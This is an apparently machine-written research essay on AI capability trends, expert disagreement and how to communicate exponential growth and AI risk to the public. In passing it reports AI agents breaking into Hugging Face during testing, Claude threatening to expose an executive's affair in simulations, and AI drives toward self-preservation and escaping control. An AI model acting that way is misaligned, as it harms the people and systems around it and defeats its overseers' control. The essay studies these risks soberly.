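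Clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes each second, also grew exponentially for decades. It rose from 740 kHz in 1971 to 3.8 GHz in 2004, doubling about every 2.7 years. Intel expected the design behind its Pentium 4 to reach about 10 GHz, but the chip never got past 3.8 GHz. If the trend had continued, processors would have run at about 300 GHz by 2021, but the fastest desktop processors that year ran at a little over 5 GHz.

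In 2004 nobody could have told from the curves for clock speed and transistor count alone which would stop rising. Clock speeds stalled because of a physical limit. Engineers had been lowering the voltage as transistors shrank, which kept faster chips from overheating, but eventually they couldn't lower it much further. They could still fit more transistors on a chip, and they used many of these to put several processors side by side, so computers kept getting more powerful.

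Some AI researchers cite Moore's law as a reason to distrust extrapolation altogether. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports one researcher's argument that extrapolating Moore's law would eventually give us transistors smaller than the Planck length, which is far below the size of an atom. The trend must therefore end. But Moore's law held for about half a century, so knowing that a trend has a limit isn't enough to tell whether AI will become dangerous before reaching it.

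### Better scores without better work

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case for expecting AI's effects to be slow. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. After researchers improve a model, companies still have to build products with it, people have to learn to use those products, and organisations have to change how they work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign their factories around electric motors.

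Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that tests are a poor guide to usefulness. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in its developer's tests, but it missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it.

METR's tests have some of the same weaknesses. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while most jobs involve other people and vaguer goals. Horizons for computer work that depends on seeing the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. AI also performed substantially worse when METR judged its work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. In April, about a month after METR put the horizon of Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) noted that AI was still failing at more than 95% of remote freelance projects. Newsroom America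 reports that Kapoor was not surprised that AI fell short on the open-ended tasks in METR's November update.

In a 2025 reply to the essay, the AI Futures Project said that people had adopted chatbots unusually quickly. Its own scenario doesn't need the whole economy to adopt AI, because an AI company could automate its research first. Later that year, members of the two camps published a list of points they agreed on, including that AI would remain a normal technology until it could match top experts at nearly all mental work, and that a system that did so soon would not be normal. Much of their dispute is therefore about whether progress will continue that far.

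METR's study of Anthropic in 2026 offers some evidence on automated research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using the best internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. Yet the company's models were improving only 1.9 times as fast as before. METR considered the estimates very weak evidence, partly because staff had put little effort into them. It also pointed out that a company doesn't speed up as much as the individuals in it.

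A simple formula shows why. If AI makes a fraction $f$ of the work $s$ times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

If AI does half of a job 12 times as fast, the whole job goes only 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI did that half instantly, the job would go only twice as fast. But if AI could do 90% of the job 12 times as fast, the whole job would go 5.7 times as fast. Small speedups at work today are therefore weaker evidence about the future if AI is taking on more kinds of work.

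The normal-technology argument is a better reason to doubt sudden mass unemployment than to doubt that AI could escape human control. AI cannot replace workers until employers adopt it, but it could escape control before then. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested.

### When your own failures count

A person's own bad results with AI are good evidence about whether it is reliable enough for her job. Suppose a bookkeeper needs software that gets 98% of invoices right, and an AI system gets 3 of 20 wrong. A system that met her standard would get 3 or more of 20 wrong less than 1% of the time, so she should reject this one, whatever its time horizon.

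METR's main figure is for tasks that AI completes half the time, a success rate too low for processing invoices. METR's fitted curve for Opus 4.6 gives a 50% success rate on tasks that take people 12 hours, and 80% on tasks that take about 70 minutes. Extending the curve to a 98% success rate gives tasks of about one minute. METR warns that the curve fits very easy tasks badly, so the one-minute figure is only a rough illustration and could well be too low. But it shows how a model can do some 12-hour tasks and still be unreliable at short ones.

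A METR researcher estimates that measuring a 99% horizon, the length of task an AI can complete 99% of the time, would take about 300 highly diverse tasks of each length. A bookkeeper who has checked AI's work on several hundred invoices may therefore know more than METR does about how reliably AI handles invoices.

AI agents' results can vary a lot even within one company. At OpenAI, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. An engineer who writes that code and finds the agents disappointing is probably right about her own work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to fix. A user who checks the work carefully may therefore rightly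 have a lower opinion of AI than one who doesn't.

METR expects the length of tasks that AI can complete with high reliability to grow in much the same way as the length it can complete 50% or 80% of the time. A bookkeeper who tests today's models on her work would therefore need to repeat the test with newer ones before concluding that AI won't be able to do her job.

### Warnings from companies that sell AI

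Most Americans distrust the people who run AI companies. In Quinnipiac University's September poll, 45% had no trust in them, 29% did not have much, and only 3% had a lot.

A company that warns that its AI is dangerously powerful is also telling investors that the AI is powerful. Infobae notes, for example, that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares on the stock market when it invited METR to examine its progress. This is a fair reason for caution, though it doesn't make the findings false.

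A company's warning deserves less weight if the company would probably have given it even if it were false. Suppose a company would announce a dangerous breakthrough 90% of the time if it had made one, and 60% of the time if it hadn't, because such announcements attract money. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance of a breakthrough should raise that only to 60% after hearing the announcement. If the company would make a false announcement only 10% of the time, she should raise it to 90%. An admission that hurts the company therefore deserves more weight than one that helps it sell shares. OpenAI's statement that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face was a harmful admission of this kind, because it meant that OpenAI's controls had failed.

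Someone who distrusts AI companies should also doubt their reassurances. A company that would exaggerate its AI's power for profit could play down the risks for the same reason. Distrust is a good reason to look for evidence from other sources, but it doesn't make the danger less likely.

Outside testers can't fully solve this problem, because they depend on the companies for access. Anthropic said it made the redactions in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR was free to publish its broadest conclusions about risk and to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions.

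OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR says that it didn't change its conclusions or tone as a result, but that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A reader who can't see the evidence can reasonably be less sure of the conclusions than METR is.

### Experts who disagree

Many experts share laypeople's doubts that AI will cause a catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and 111 responded. Of those who took part, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, and 42% thought artificial general intelligence was too far away to be worth worrying about.

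Field found two clusters of opinion. Some experts saw AI as a tool that people could always switch off, while others expected advanced AI to act as an agent and develop drives such as self-preservation. Those who saw AI as a tool knew less about AI safety research. Overall, 63% of the experts had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on.

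Field suggests that some experts are sceptical because they don't know this research. That may be true, but the links between scepticism and unfamiliarity were fairly weak, and experts who think the danger is far-fetched also have less reason to read about it. The sample was also small, and most of its safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme.

Reading warnings about technology shifted the experts' opinions only slightly towards concern, and the shift could have been due to chance. Field randomly gave them one of three warnings or a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Only 87 people got past this part of the survey, so Field could easily have missed a small effect.

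The Forecasting Research Institute tried much longer discussions in an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree investigate a question together, and published the results in 2024. For eight weeks, 11 sceptics of AI risk, mostly superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about it read and debated. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%.

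The two groups' forecasts were much closer for the distant future. The sceptics gave AI a 30% chance of causing an extremely bad outcome within the next 1,000 years, and the concerned group gave it 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon AI could become that dangerous.

The two groups argued for eight weeks without settling the question, so a layperson isn't unreasonable to side with the sceptics. But their disagreement can't justify near-certainty that AI is safe. Someone who trusted both groups equally would average their estimates and put the risk by 2100 at about 10%.

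### How to test a doubt

The collaborators also looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. One of the best they found was whether METR or a similar group would conclude before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Even that answer would have resolved only a small part of their disagreement.

Anyone who doubts a trend can try the same exercise by writing down which step she doubts, what result would change her mind and when she will check. The result should be one that she and someone who believes the claim would predict differently. Suppose one person expects time horizons to keep doubling every four months and another expects them to double every twelve. After $m$ months, their predictions differ by a factor of

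$$2^{m/4 - m/12} = 2^{m/6}$$

After six months, the two predictions differ only by a factor of two, which is about as large as the usual error in METR's estimates. After a year, one prediction is eightfold growth and the other is twofold. After 18 months, they are about 23-fold and 2.8-fold, and researchers could probably tell them apart even with a noisy measurement.

If horizons then turned out to have grown 20-fold, a doubter who responds to evidence would accept that she had been wrong about the growth, though she could still doubt that it would lead to disaster. A doubter who doesn't would decide only then that the tests were too easy or that the companies had lied. Either objection could be true, but she could have raised it before she knew the result.

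People who believe the warnings should take the same test. Cotra did so when she published a range of about 15 to 40 hours for the end of 2026 and admitted within two months that her forecasts looked much too conservative. But someone who takes fast growth as proof of danger and slow growth as a sign that companies are hiding their best models isn't learning from either result.

The friend with the holiday plan could say she would take the doubling more seriously if next year's best chatbot got 19 out of 20 new itineraries right, but she would then have to test it on all 20.

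## Presenting growth with numbers, graphs and demonstrations

People estimate exponential growth better when they work through it one doubling at a time, and when they are given a doubling time instead of a growth rate as a percentage. Graphs can help too, but the right kind depends on what the reader wants to know. Nearly all the evidence comes from studies of epidemics and the climate. We found no experiment that shows people measurements of AI progress and then asks whether they believe the trend.

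### One doubling at a time

Lammers and colleagues ran their three studies on Mechanical Turk in the second half of March 2020, when American coronavirus cases were doubling every three days. In the first study, people guessed how many cases there had been on each of the past five days. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they underestimated the growth by 46%. Conservatives made a larger error than liberals.

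The second study tested a short warning. Before guessing the past week's cases, half the participants read that many people wrongly imagine a steady increase, and that the number was doubling every three days. Their guesses reflected more of the acceleration than the other participants' did, and they supported social distancing more.

The third study is a better test because all the participants read the same facts, the current number of cases and the doubling time, before estimating the number of cases 15 days later. One group estimated only the final figure, while the other first made four intermediate estimates, three days apart. The second group's final estimates were 173% higher, and it also supported distancing and a lockdown more strongly. The article's text gives p-values for the increases in support in the two studies (0.019 and 0.024) but not their size, so the effect on opinion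 may have been small.

Most earlier attempts to correct the bias with instructions had failed. Lammers and colleagues suggest that theirs worked because the virus threatened everyone and was constantly in the news. AI progress is less pressing for most people, so the same exercise might be less effective.

The exercise also improves people's arithmetic more reliably than their forecasts. Five doublings in 15 days would multiply the cases by 32, but the epidemic soon slowed. *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences* (Romano, Sotis and colleagues, 2020) shows American deaths rising from 39,014 on 18 April to 54,256 a week later, a rate that doubles deaths about every 15 days. Someone who counts nine doublings from one-hour AI tasks to 512-hour tasks has done the sum correctly, but she has also assumed that the growth will continue through all nine.

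### Doubling times and dates

*How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (Schonger and Sele, 2020) gives the full results for the 459 Swiss students who estimated the spread of a disease from 974 cases. Two of the four groups estimated numbers of cases after 30 days, and the other two estimated how long the country would take to reach a million cases. Within each pair, one group got growth rates (26% a day, or 9% with measures such as distancing) and the other got the equivalent doubling times of three and eight days.

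| Question | Correct answer | Median answer, growth rates | Median answer, doubling times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases after 30 days, fast growth | 1 million | 15,000 | 256,000 |
| Cases after 30 days, slow growth | 13,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Cases avoided by slowing the growth | 985,000 | 8,600 | 82,000 |
| Days until 1 million cases, fast growth | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Days until 1 million cases, slow growth | 80 | 90 | 80 |
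| Days gained by slowing the growth | 50 | 60 | 50 |

Asking students to estimate time instead of cases helped even more than giving them the doubling time, and the advantage remains when all the errors are measured in days. The median student who estimated cases from a doubling time answered 256,000 when the correct figure was about a million. With cases doubling every three days, that is an error of about six days. The median student who estimated cases from a growth rate was about 18 days out. In the groups that estimated time directly, the median answer was exactly right.

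Medians don't show how many people still got it wrong. Even when students were given doubling times, 36% underestimated how many days the measures would gain, and 87% underestimated how many cases they would avoid.

For AI, this suggests asking when a system will be able to do a three-month project, instead of how long a task it will manage in three years. In the worked case that starts from one-hour tasks, lengthening the doubling time from four months to eight would put such a project six years away instead of three. "Slowing down would gain us three years" is probably easier to understand than saying that, after three years, AI would manage 23-hour tasks instead of 512-hour ones.

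When the Forecasting Research Institute asked the public for a date, the median answer for eight-hour tasks was still 2037, later than even a straight line implied. The Swiss students only had to work out the consequences of a fixed growth rate. The institute's participants also had to decide whether the growth would last, which they couldn't learn from a better statement of it.

### Linear and logarithmic graphs

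On a linear axis, equal distances stand for equal amounts, so the step from 1 to 2 hours is as tall as the step from 11 to 12. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 2 hours is as tall as the step from 6 to 12. Exponential growth curves upwards on a linear axis but forms a straight line on a logarithmic one, and a steeper line means a higher percentage growth rate.

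Romano and colleagues showed 2,074 Americans a graph of the country's coronavirus deaths up to 18 April 2020. About half saw a linear axis and the rest saw a logarithmic one. They were asked whether deaths had increased more from 31 March to 6 April or from 6 to 12 April. The study's regressions imply that 84% of the linear group and 41% of the logarithmic group answered correctly. With an invented disease, where nobody could rely on the news, the shares were 92% and 10%.

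Tossing a coin would have given 50%, so the logarithmic graph misled people. They probably thought the steeper part of the line showed the larger increase. But an epidemic can grow by a smaller percentage each week and still add more deaths, because the percentage applies to a larger total. The question was about the number of deaths added, which a linear graph shows directly. The logarithmic graph would have been better for a question about the percentage growth rate.

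The evidence is mixed on whether logarithmic axes help people predict growth. Romano and colleagues asked their participants to predict the number of deaths a week later. About 41% of the linear group and 30% of the logarithmic group gave a figure within the range of a standard forecasting model, and the logarithmic group tended to guess too high. But *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* found that logarithmic axes helped people extrapolate growth of about 31%, because they only had to extend a straight line. By April, American deaths no longer formed a straight line on a logarithmic axis, which may explain why that axis didn't help in Romano and colleagues' study.

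It is doubtful whether the choice between a linear and a logarithmic axis changes opinions. Romano and colleagues conclude that the linear graph made people more worried about the health crisis and more inclined to keep businesses closed for longer. But in the simple comparison between the two groups, none of the differences in health worry or policy preferences was statistically significant. They became significant only after adjusting for several factors, including people's answers to the questions about the graph. The type of graph had strongly affected those answers, so adjusting for them could produce a difference that the graph didn't cause. *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support*, a survey experiment with 2,500 Canadians in April 2020, found that the choice of axis made no difference to support for confinement.

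### Did the lake freeze?

A yes-or-no record can make a slow trend look larger than a curve does. In *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues told 799 Americans about an invented town where people skated on a lake in winter. Some saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature over about 80 years, while others saw a graph showing only whether the lake had frozen each winter. The researchers generated the graphs in pairs with equally strong trends.

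On a scale from 1 to 10, people who saw the lake data rated the effect of climate change on the town at 7.5, compared with 6.6 for people who saw the temperature data. The published version, *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), reports a difference of 0.40 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54), so a random person from the lake group would give a higher rating than a random person from the temperature group about 61% of the time. The lake group also thought the temperature had changed more, even though they hadn't seen any temperatures.

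Liu and colleagues tested the explanation that people see a sudden shift in yes-or-no data. In a second experiment, 73% of those who saw the lake data and 56% of those who saw temperatures reported such a shift, although the underlying change was gradual in both. The question defined a shift as any pronounced deviation from the typical pattern, so some people may have been thinking of a single odd winter. Those who saw a shift gave higher ratings. Feelings about skating don't seem to be the main cause, because when the trend was clear, labels such as "above 29°F" worked about as well as "did not freeze".

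Rachit Dubey, one of the researchers, defended this approach to Grist, saying, "We are not hoodwinking people." He has a point, because both records can be true, and whether a lake freezes matters more to the people who live beside it than a change in the average temperature. There is also no correct score for how much climate change has affected a town, so 7.5 isn't necessarily a worse answer than 6.6.

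But many people came away believing in a sudden shift that didn't happen. The change in how often a lake freezes also depends on the lake chosen. Suppose a lake freezes whenever the average winter temperature is below 0°C, winters vary with a standard deviation of 2°C, and the climate warms by 2°C. If the average rises from −1°C to 1°C, the share of winters with ice falls from 69% to 31%. At a colder lake, where the average rises from −6°C to −4°C, the share falls only from 99.9% to 98%. Although both lakes warmed equally, the first lake's record would alarm people and the second's would reassure them.

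When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with real data, they chose the five lakes with the strongest trends. That was reasonable for testing how people read graphs, but a campaign that did the same would exaggerate the typical change. A fairer display would include lakes chosen before anyone looked at the results, with the temperatures next to them.

### One AI trend in four forms

Four of the time horizons that Lee lists can show how each format presents growth. The last two columns give each point's height on a graph 10 cm tall, with the logarithmic axis starting at 4 minutes.

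| Model | Date | Time horizon | Height, linear axis | Height, logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 0.06 cm | 0 cm |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 0.6 cm | 4.4 cm |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 2.5 cm | 7.3 cm |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 10 cm | 10 cm |

The series can be presented as a growth rate, which averaged 16% a month. People can easily compare this with other percentages, such as inflation, but it hides the compounding, since few people would guess that 35 months at 16% multiplies the horizon by 180. The same growth is about 490% a year, which sounds far more dramatic, so a speaker can make it seem slow or fast by choosing a monthly or annual rate.

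The series had a doubling time of 4.7 months. A doubling time is easy to count forward from, which is probably why the Swiss students did better with this format. But a single doubling time makes the growth sound more regular than it was. Between successive models in the table, the doubling time fell from 6.3 months to 3.7 and then to 3. A listener also can't work out from a doubling time or a growth rate whether AI is now at four minutes or 12 hours.

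The logarithmic graph shows the change of pace because its line gets steeper. On a linear graph, even steady exponential growth looks flat for years and then seems to shoot up just before the present, so readers can't easily tell steady growth from accelerating growth. But the logarithmic graph makes large differences look small. The nine-hour gap between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6 takes up less space on it than the 36-minute gap between GPT-4 and o1.

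A logarithmic axis also makes the uncertainty look smaller. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, or from 8 cm to 13 cm on the logarithmic graph. On the linear graph it would run from 4 cm to 55 cm, far off the top of the page. The uncertainty affects the apparent acceleration, because if the true figure was 5 hours, the last doubling time was about 8 months instead of 3.

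Finally, one can turn the series into a list of when AI could first do tasks of a given length, counting only these four models and a success rate of at least 50%:

- **December 2024:** tasks that take a person half an hour
- **August 2025:** tasks that take two hours
- **February 2026:** tasks that take eight hours

This version is the easiest to picture, especially when a real task replaces each length. But like the lake record, it shows only yes or no, which hides gradual change. METR's curve for Opus 4.6 implies a success rate of about 56% on eight-hour tasks. If success fell with task length as slowly for o1 as for Opus 4.6, o1 could already do about 19% of them in December 2024. The list shows this gradual rise as an ability that first appears in February 2026.

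The writer of a task list can make AI progress look unbroken by including only tasks AI has mastered, or nonexistent by including only those it still fails. To avoid both, the writer could choose the tasks in advance, give the success rate for each, and leave the date blank where AI still fails.

### Tests and demonstrations with AI

The closest test with AI material is an experiment described in UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang studied four groups totaling 2,440 American adults. Three groups read that experts expected AI capable of replacing workers in many professions to arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group, and the fourth read no forecast. Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own jobs and other people's.

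The dates hardly changed those estimates or people's support for policies such as retraining. The effect on worry is unclear because the university's account is contradictory. According to that account, shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, but only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry. The researchers suggest people may have found 2060 more credible.

Menon and Zhang conclude that beliefs about automation are hard to change. Participants had some reason not to change theirs, since they read a prediction without the measurements behind it. Ignoring the earliest date was also sensible, because AI has not replaced most teachers or nurses as of late 2026. The experiment shows that a date alone does little to persuade people, but it didn't test whether a graph of time horizons would persuade them.

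*Anticipating AI* (Fossett, 2026) may be more relevant. This trial studies how beliefs about technological progress affect people's decisions to learn. The researchers planned to finish the intervention on 30 September 2026, and they are keeping the design secret until the study is complete so that participants don't find out about it. The registration includes no results.

Some organisations prefer to show AI at work. CivAI, a non-profit that gives live software demonstrations, says they provide "simple, intuitive, and incontrovertible" evidence. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress in First-of-its-Kind Tech Exhibition* (2025) reports that the group brought research teams to a congressional office building in February 2025 to demonstrate advanced systems. Neither source reports what the audiences believed before and after. A live demonstration, like an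 evening spent using a new model, can correct an outdated idea of what AI can do, but it cannot show how fast AI is improving.

Showing an old model's answer beside a new one's would at least let the audience compare two dates. We found no experiment that tests how this affects people's beliefs about AI progress, and a presenter can easily rig the comparison by choosing which request to show. Suppose an old model gets 40% of requests right and a new one gets 50%, and their results are independent. For any one request, there is a 30% chance that only the new model succeeds and a 20% chance that only the old one does. A presenter who tried 20 requests would have about a 99.9% chance of finding at least one that showed improvement, and about a 99% chance of finding at least one that showed decline. The audience should therefore see all 20, or a few drawn at random. To judge the pace of progress,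 they would also need answers from at least three models of different ages.

The methods that worked for epidemics and lakes have not been tested for AI. Most people know what an infection or a frozen lake is, but a time horizon takes a paragraph to explain, and people may distrust the company or laboratory that measured it. In a useful experiment, researchers would randomly assign people to see the same time horizons in one of the four forms above, or to see nothing. Participants would then estimate how long a task AI will manage in two years if the growth continues and, separately, how likely the growth is to continue. A format that improved only the first estimate would have corrected people's arithmetic without changing whether they believe the trend will last.

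## Messages about extinction and about everyday harms

Campaigners can talk about jobs and children instead of having to explain a growth curve. In the main test of such messages, Americans said that warnings about jobs and children would move them to act more than warnings about extinction would. Other experiments found that reading about catastrophe changes some opinions about AI and doesn't consistently reduce concern about present harms. But a message about jobs can increase support for regulation without making people more likely to believe a claim based on trends.

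### How the message test worked

On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans online to learn which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They had written 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

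They used a technique called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff:

1. A respondent sees four of the 18 messages, chosen at random.
2. She picks the most compelling of the four and the least compelling.
3. She repeats this with new sets until she has answered 15 questions.

Each message therefore came up about three times per respondent, or roughly 3,500 times in all. A simple way to score a message is

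$$s = \frac{b - w}{n}$$

where $n$ is how often people saw it, $b$ is how often they picked it as best and $w$ is how often they picked it as worst. A score of zero means that people chose it as best exactly as often as they chose it as worst.

The advantage over an ordinary rating scale is that people can't call everything very important. They have to give something up.

Messages about jobs scored highest, and those about children also did very well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored modestly. People more often picked the other three themes as least persuasive, and existential risk came last overall. It was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, and even among 18- to 24-year-olds it came only fourth of six.

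Two of the four researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, one for the agency Blue State and one for the Centre for Future Generations, all organisations that campaign or advise on policy. They write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they had no obvious reason to want the extinction message to come last. But they had already used an earlier survey to argue for everyday themes, and they present the test as confirmation.

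### What a ranking leaves out

Every MaxDiff question produces one winner and one loser, so the scores always average zero. Some theme has to come last, whether all 18 messages would lead people to protest or none would.

A standard model of such choices shows why. Suppose message $i$ has strength $u_i$, and the chance that someone picks it as the best of four is

$$\frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{4} e^{u_j}}$$

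If one message has strength 1 and the other three have strength 0, people pick it 48% of the time, and the percentage is the same if the strengths are 11 and 10. The choices therefore measure how much the messages differ in strength, but not how strong any of them is.

An average score can also hide strong support from a minority. If people choose an extinction message as best 20% of the time and as worst 40% of the time, it scores −0.2. A message they choose as best 5% of the time and as worst 5% of the time scores zero. The second message ranks higher, although people chose the extinction message as best four times as often. A petition needs only the people who feel strongly enough to sign it, so the extinction message might collect more signatures.

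Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said on a theme. One mental health message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," did so badly that removing it raises the theme's average to about zero. Three better messages about extinction might have changed that theme's position too, and Trippenbach and colleagues agree that they could test only a few possible messages.

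Respondents were predicting their own behaviour, and the test didn't have them sign a petition or write to Congress. Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups give reason to doubt the winning theme in particular, because participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

Trippenbach and colleagues explain the ranking by saying that extinction has no immediate personal stakes. Some of their results don't fit this well. Messages about children were the second choice of people who weren't parents. People aged 65 and over with adult children responded most strongly to messages about both jobs and children, though most Americans of that age have retired. The psychology group Clearer Thinking likewise found that people were more concerned about AI's effects on society than on their own lives. These findings may reflect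 people's concern for others.

Messages about weapons of mass destruction also bring death to mind, yet they did better than messages about inequality, so avoiding thoughts of death doesn't explain the ranking either. A nuclear explosion may be easier to picture than an AI system escaping human control. If that is why messages about extinction did badly, the intrusions of summer 2026 may have changed the ranking since the test.

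### Agreement, salience and action

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that three years of extinction warnings failed to mobilise the public. Most Americans polled in September 2026 saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, but this doesn't contradict the argument, which is about salience and action rather than agreement. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that around 60% of people were already worried about losing control of AI in 2025.

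Far more people can agree with a warning about AI than bring up AI themselves. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59% of Americans agreed and 26% disagreed. But when the Existential Risk Observatory let people answer in their own words, only about 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch respondents mentioned AI, according to Rethink Priorities.

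Among those who disagreed with the statement, 36% said that other priorities were more important, and they often named climate change. People who give that answer may accept that AI could kill everyone, so showing them a growth curve wouldn't address their objection.

Trippenbach and colleagues' evidence on action is weaker, because it consists mainly of internet searches. The rise in searches for "AI regulation" in August 2025 followed reports about the suicide of Adam Raine, an American teenager. But searches about AI and suicide had also peaked in April 2023, after a man's death in Belgium, and in October 2024, after reports about another American teenager, Sewell Setzer III. Neither of those peaks came with a noticeable rise in searches for regulation. So a tragic story about one person didn't reliably lead people to search for regulation, even when that person was a child. The lawsuit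 and extensive news coverage that followed Raine's death may have mattered more.

### Do extinction stories crowd out present harms?

Some critics object instead that extinction warnings draw attention away from harm AI is already doing. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to these critics, quotes a 2023 editorial in the journal Nature that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

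Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested for such distraction in three experiments in 2024. The experiments had 10,800 participants in total, mostly Americans, and the researchers registered their predictions in advance. Participants read five headlines with opening lines about either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten the headlines from real ones in the style of the New York Times, so that the three sets differed in content but not in tone.

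The table shows how the existential headlines changed people's answers, compared with the control group.

| What people rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Not measured | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Not measured | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | Not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
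| Impact of immediate harm, if it happened | 1 to 10 | Not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the two results from Study 1 and the first from Study 3 are statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The −0.42 is the only sign of distraction, and it just misses that standard. It did not appear again in Study 3, which had 4,800 participants, compared with 3,000 in Study 2. If extinction headlines make present harms seem less serious, the effect is probably small.

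In Study 3, people also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post about the experiments, cites them as support for the idea that worrying about one AI risk usually makes people worry more about others. Study 1 fits that idea, because the extinction headlines increased worry about both kinds of harm. In Study 3, the effect on worry about immediate harms was smaller and could have been due to chance.

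Hoes and Gilardi measured readers' opinions within a single survey. Critics who complain of distraction are often concerned about other people, such as legislators with limited time or funders with limited money. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines that wider argument premise by premise and finds most of it doubtful. One premise is that talk of extinction created the hype and investment around AI, but the paper argues that ChatGPT more likely caused both the investment and the fear. It accepts that a warning could distract people if it dealt only with systems that don't exist yet and explicitly played down current harms. The headline experiments didn't test such warnings.

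### What one session of reading changes

A longer text about catastrophe had clearer effects. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly studied whether describing AI in human terms, such as saying that it "thinks", changes how people think about it. They found little or no immediate effect. To check that reading could change opinions at all within one session, they gave another group a "Doomsday" packet, and 97 people in that group passed a comprehension test.

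The packet contained extracts from three articles. One was an overview of catastrophic AI risks. Another reported that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had left Google and was warning of danger. The third described Anthropic's simulations in which Claude threatened to reveal an executive's affair, so it made a hidden-process claim.

After reading, people had a lower opinion of AI's impact on society and less confidence in safety testing. The data were about 147,000 times as likely if opinions of AI's impact had changed as if they hadn't. For confidence in safety testing, the ratio was 37. Opinions about whether AI would replace human workers stayed the same. Hou and colleagues call the result on loss of control inconclusive.

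That last result may understate the packet's effect. Hou and colleagues compared the Doomsday readers' answers only with their earlier ones, and used different statements about control before and after the reading. The groups that read neutral packets, about language models or the systems that recommend films and products, show what happened without the warnings.

| Change after reading | Doomsday packet | Neutral, language models | Neutral, recommendation systems |
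|---|---|---|---|
| AI is good for society | −0.40 | +0.13 | +0.05 to +0.10 |
| Testing can make AI safe | −0.32 | +0.18 to +0.27 | +0.13 to +0.16 |
| Humans could lose control of AI | −0.14 | −0.41 to −0.29 | −0.75 to −0.69 |

All three scales are four points wide. Agreement about losing control fell in every group, probably because the second set of statements was harder to agree with. It fell least among the Doomsday readers, who ended up 0.15 to 0.27 points more worried about control than people who read neutral texts about language models, although with 97 people a difference that size could be chance.

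These readers were also unusual. Hou and colleagues paid them $16.50 each and left out anyone who failed the comprehension test, whereas most people who see a warning online read a line or two. The second survey came straight after the reading, so it can't show whether the change lasted a week.

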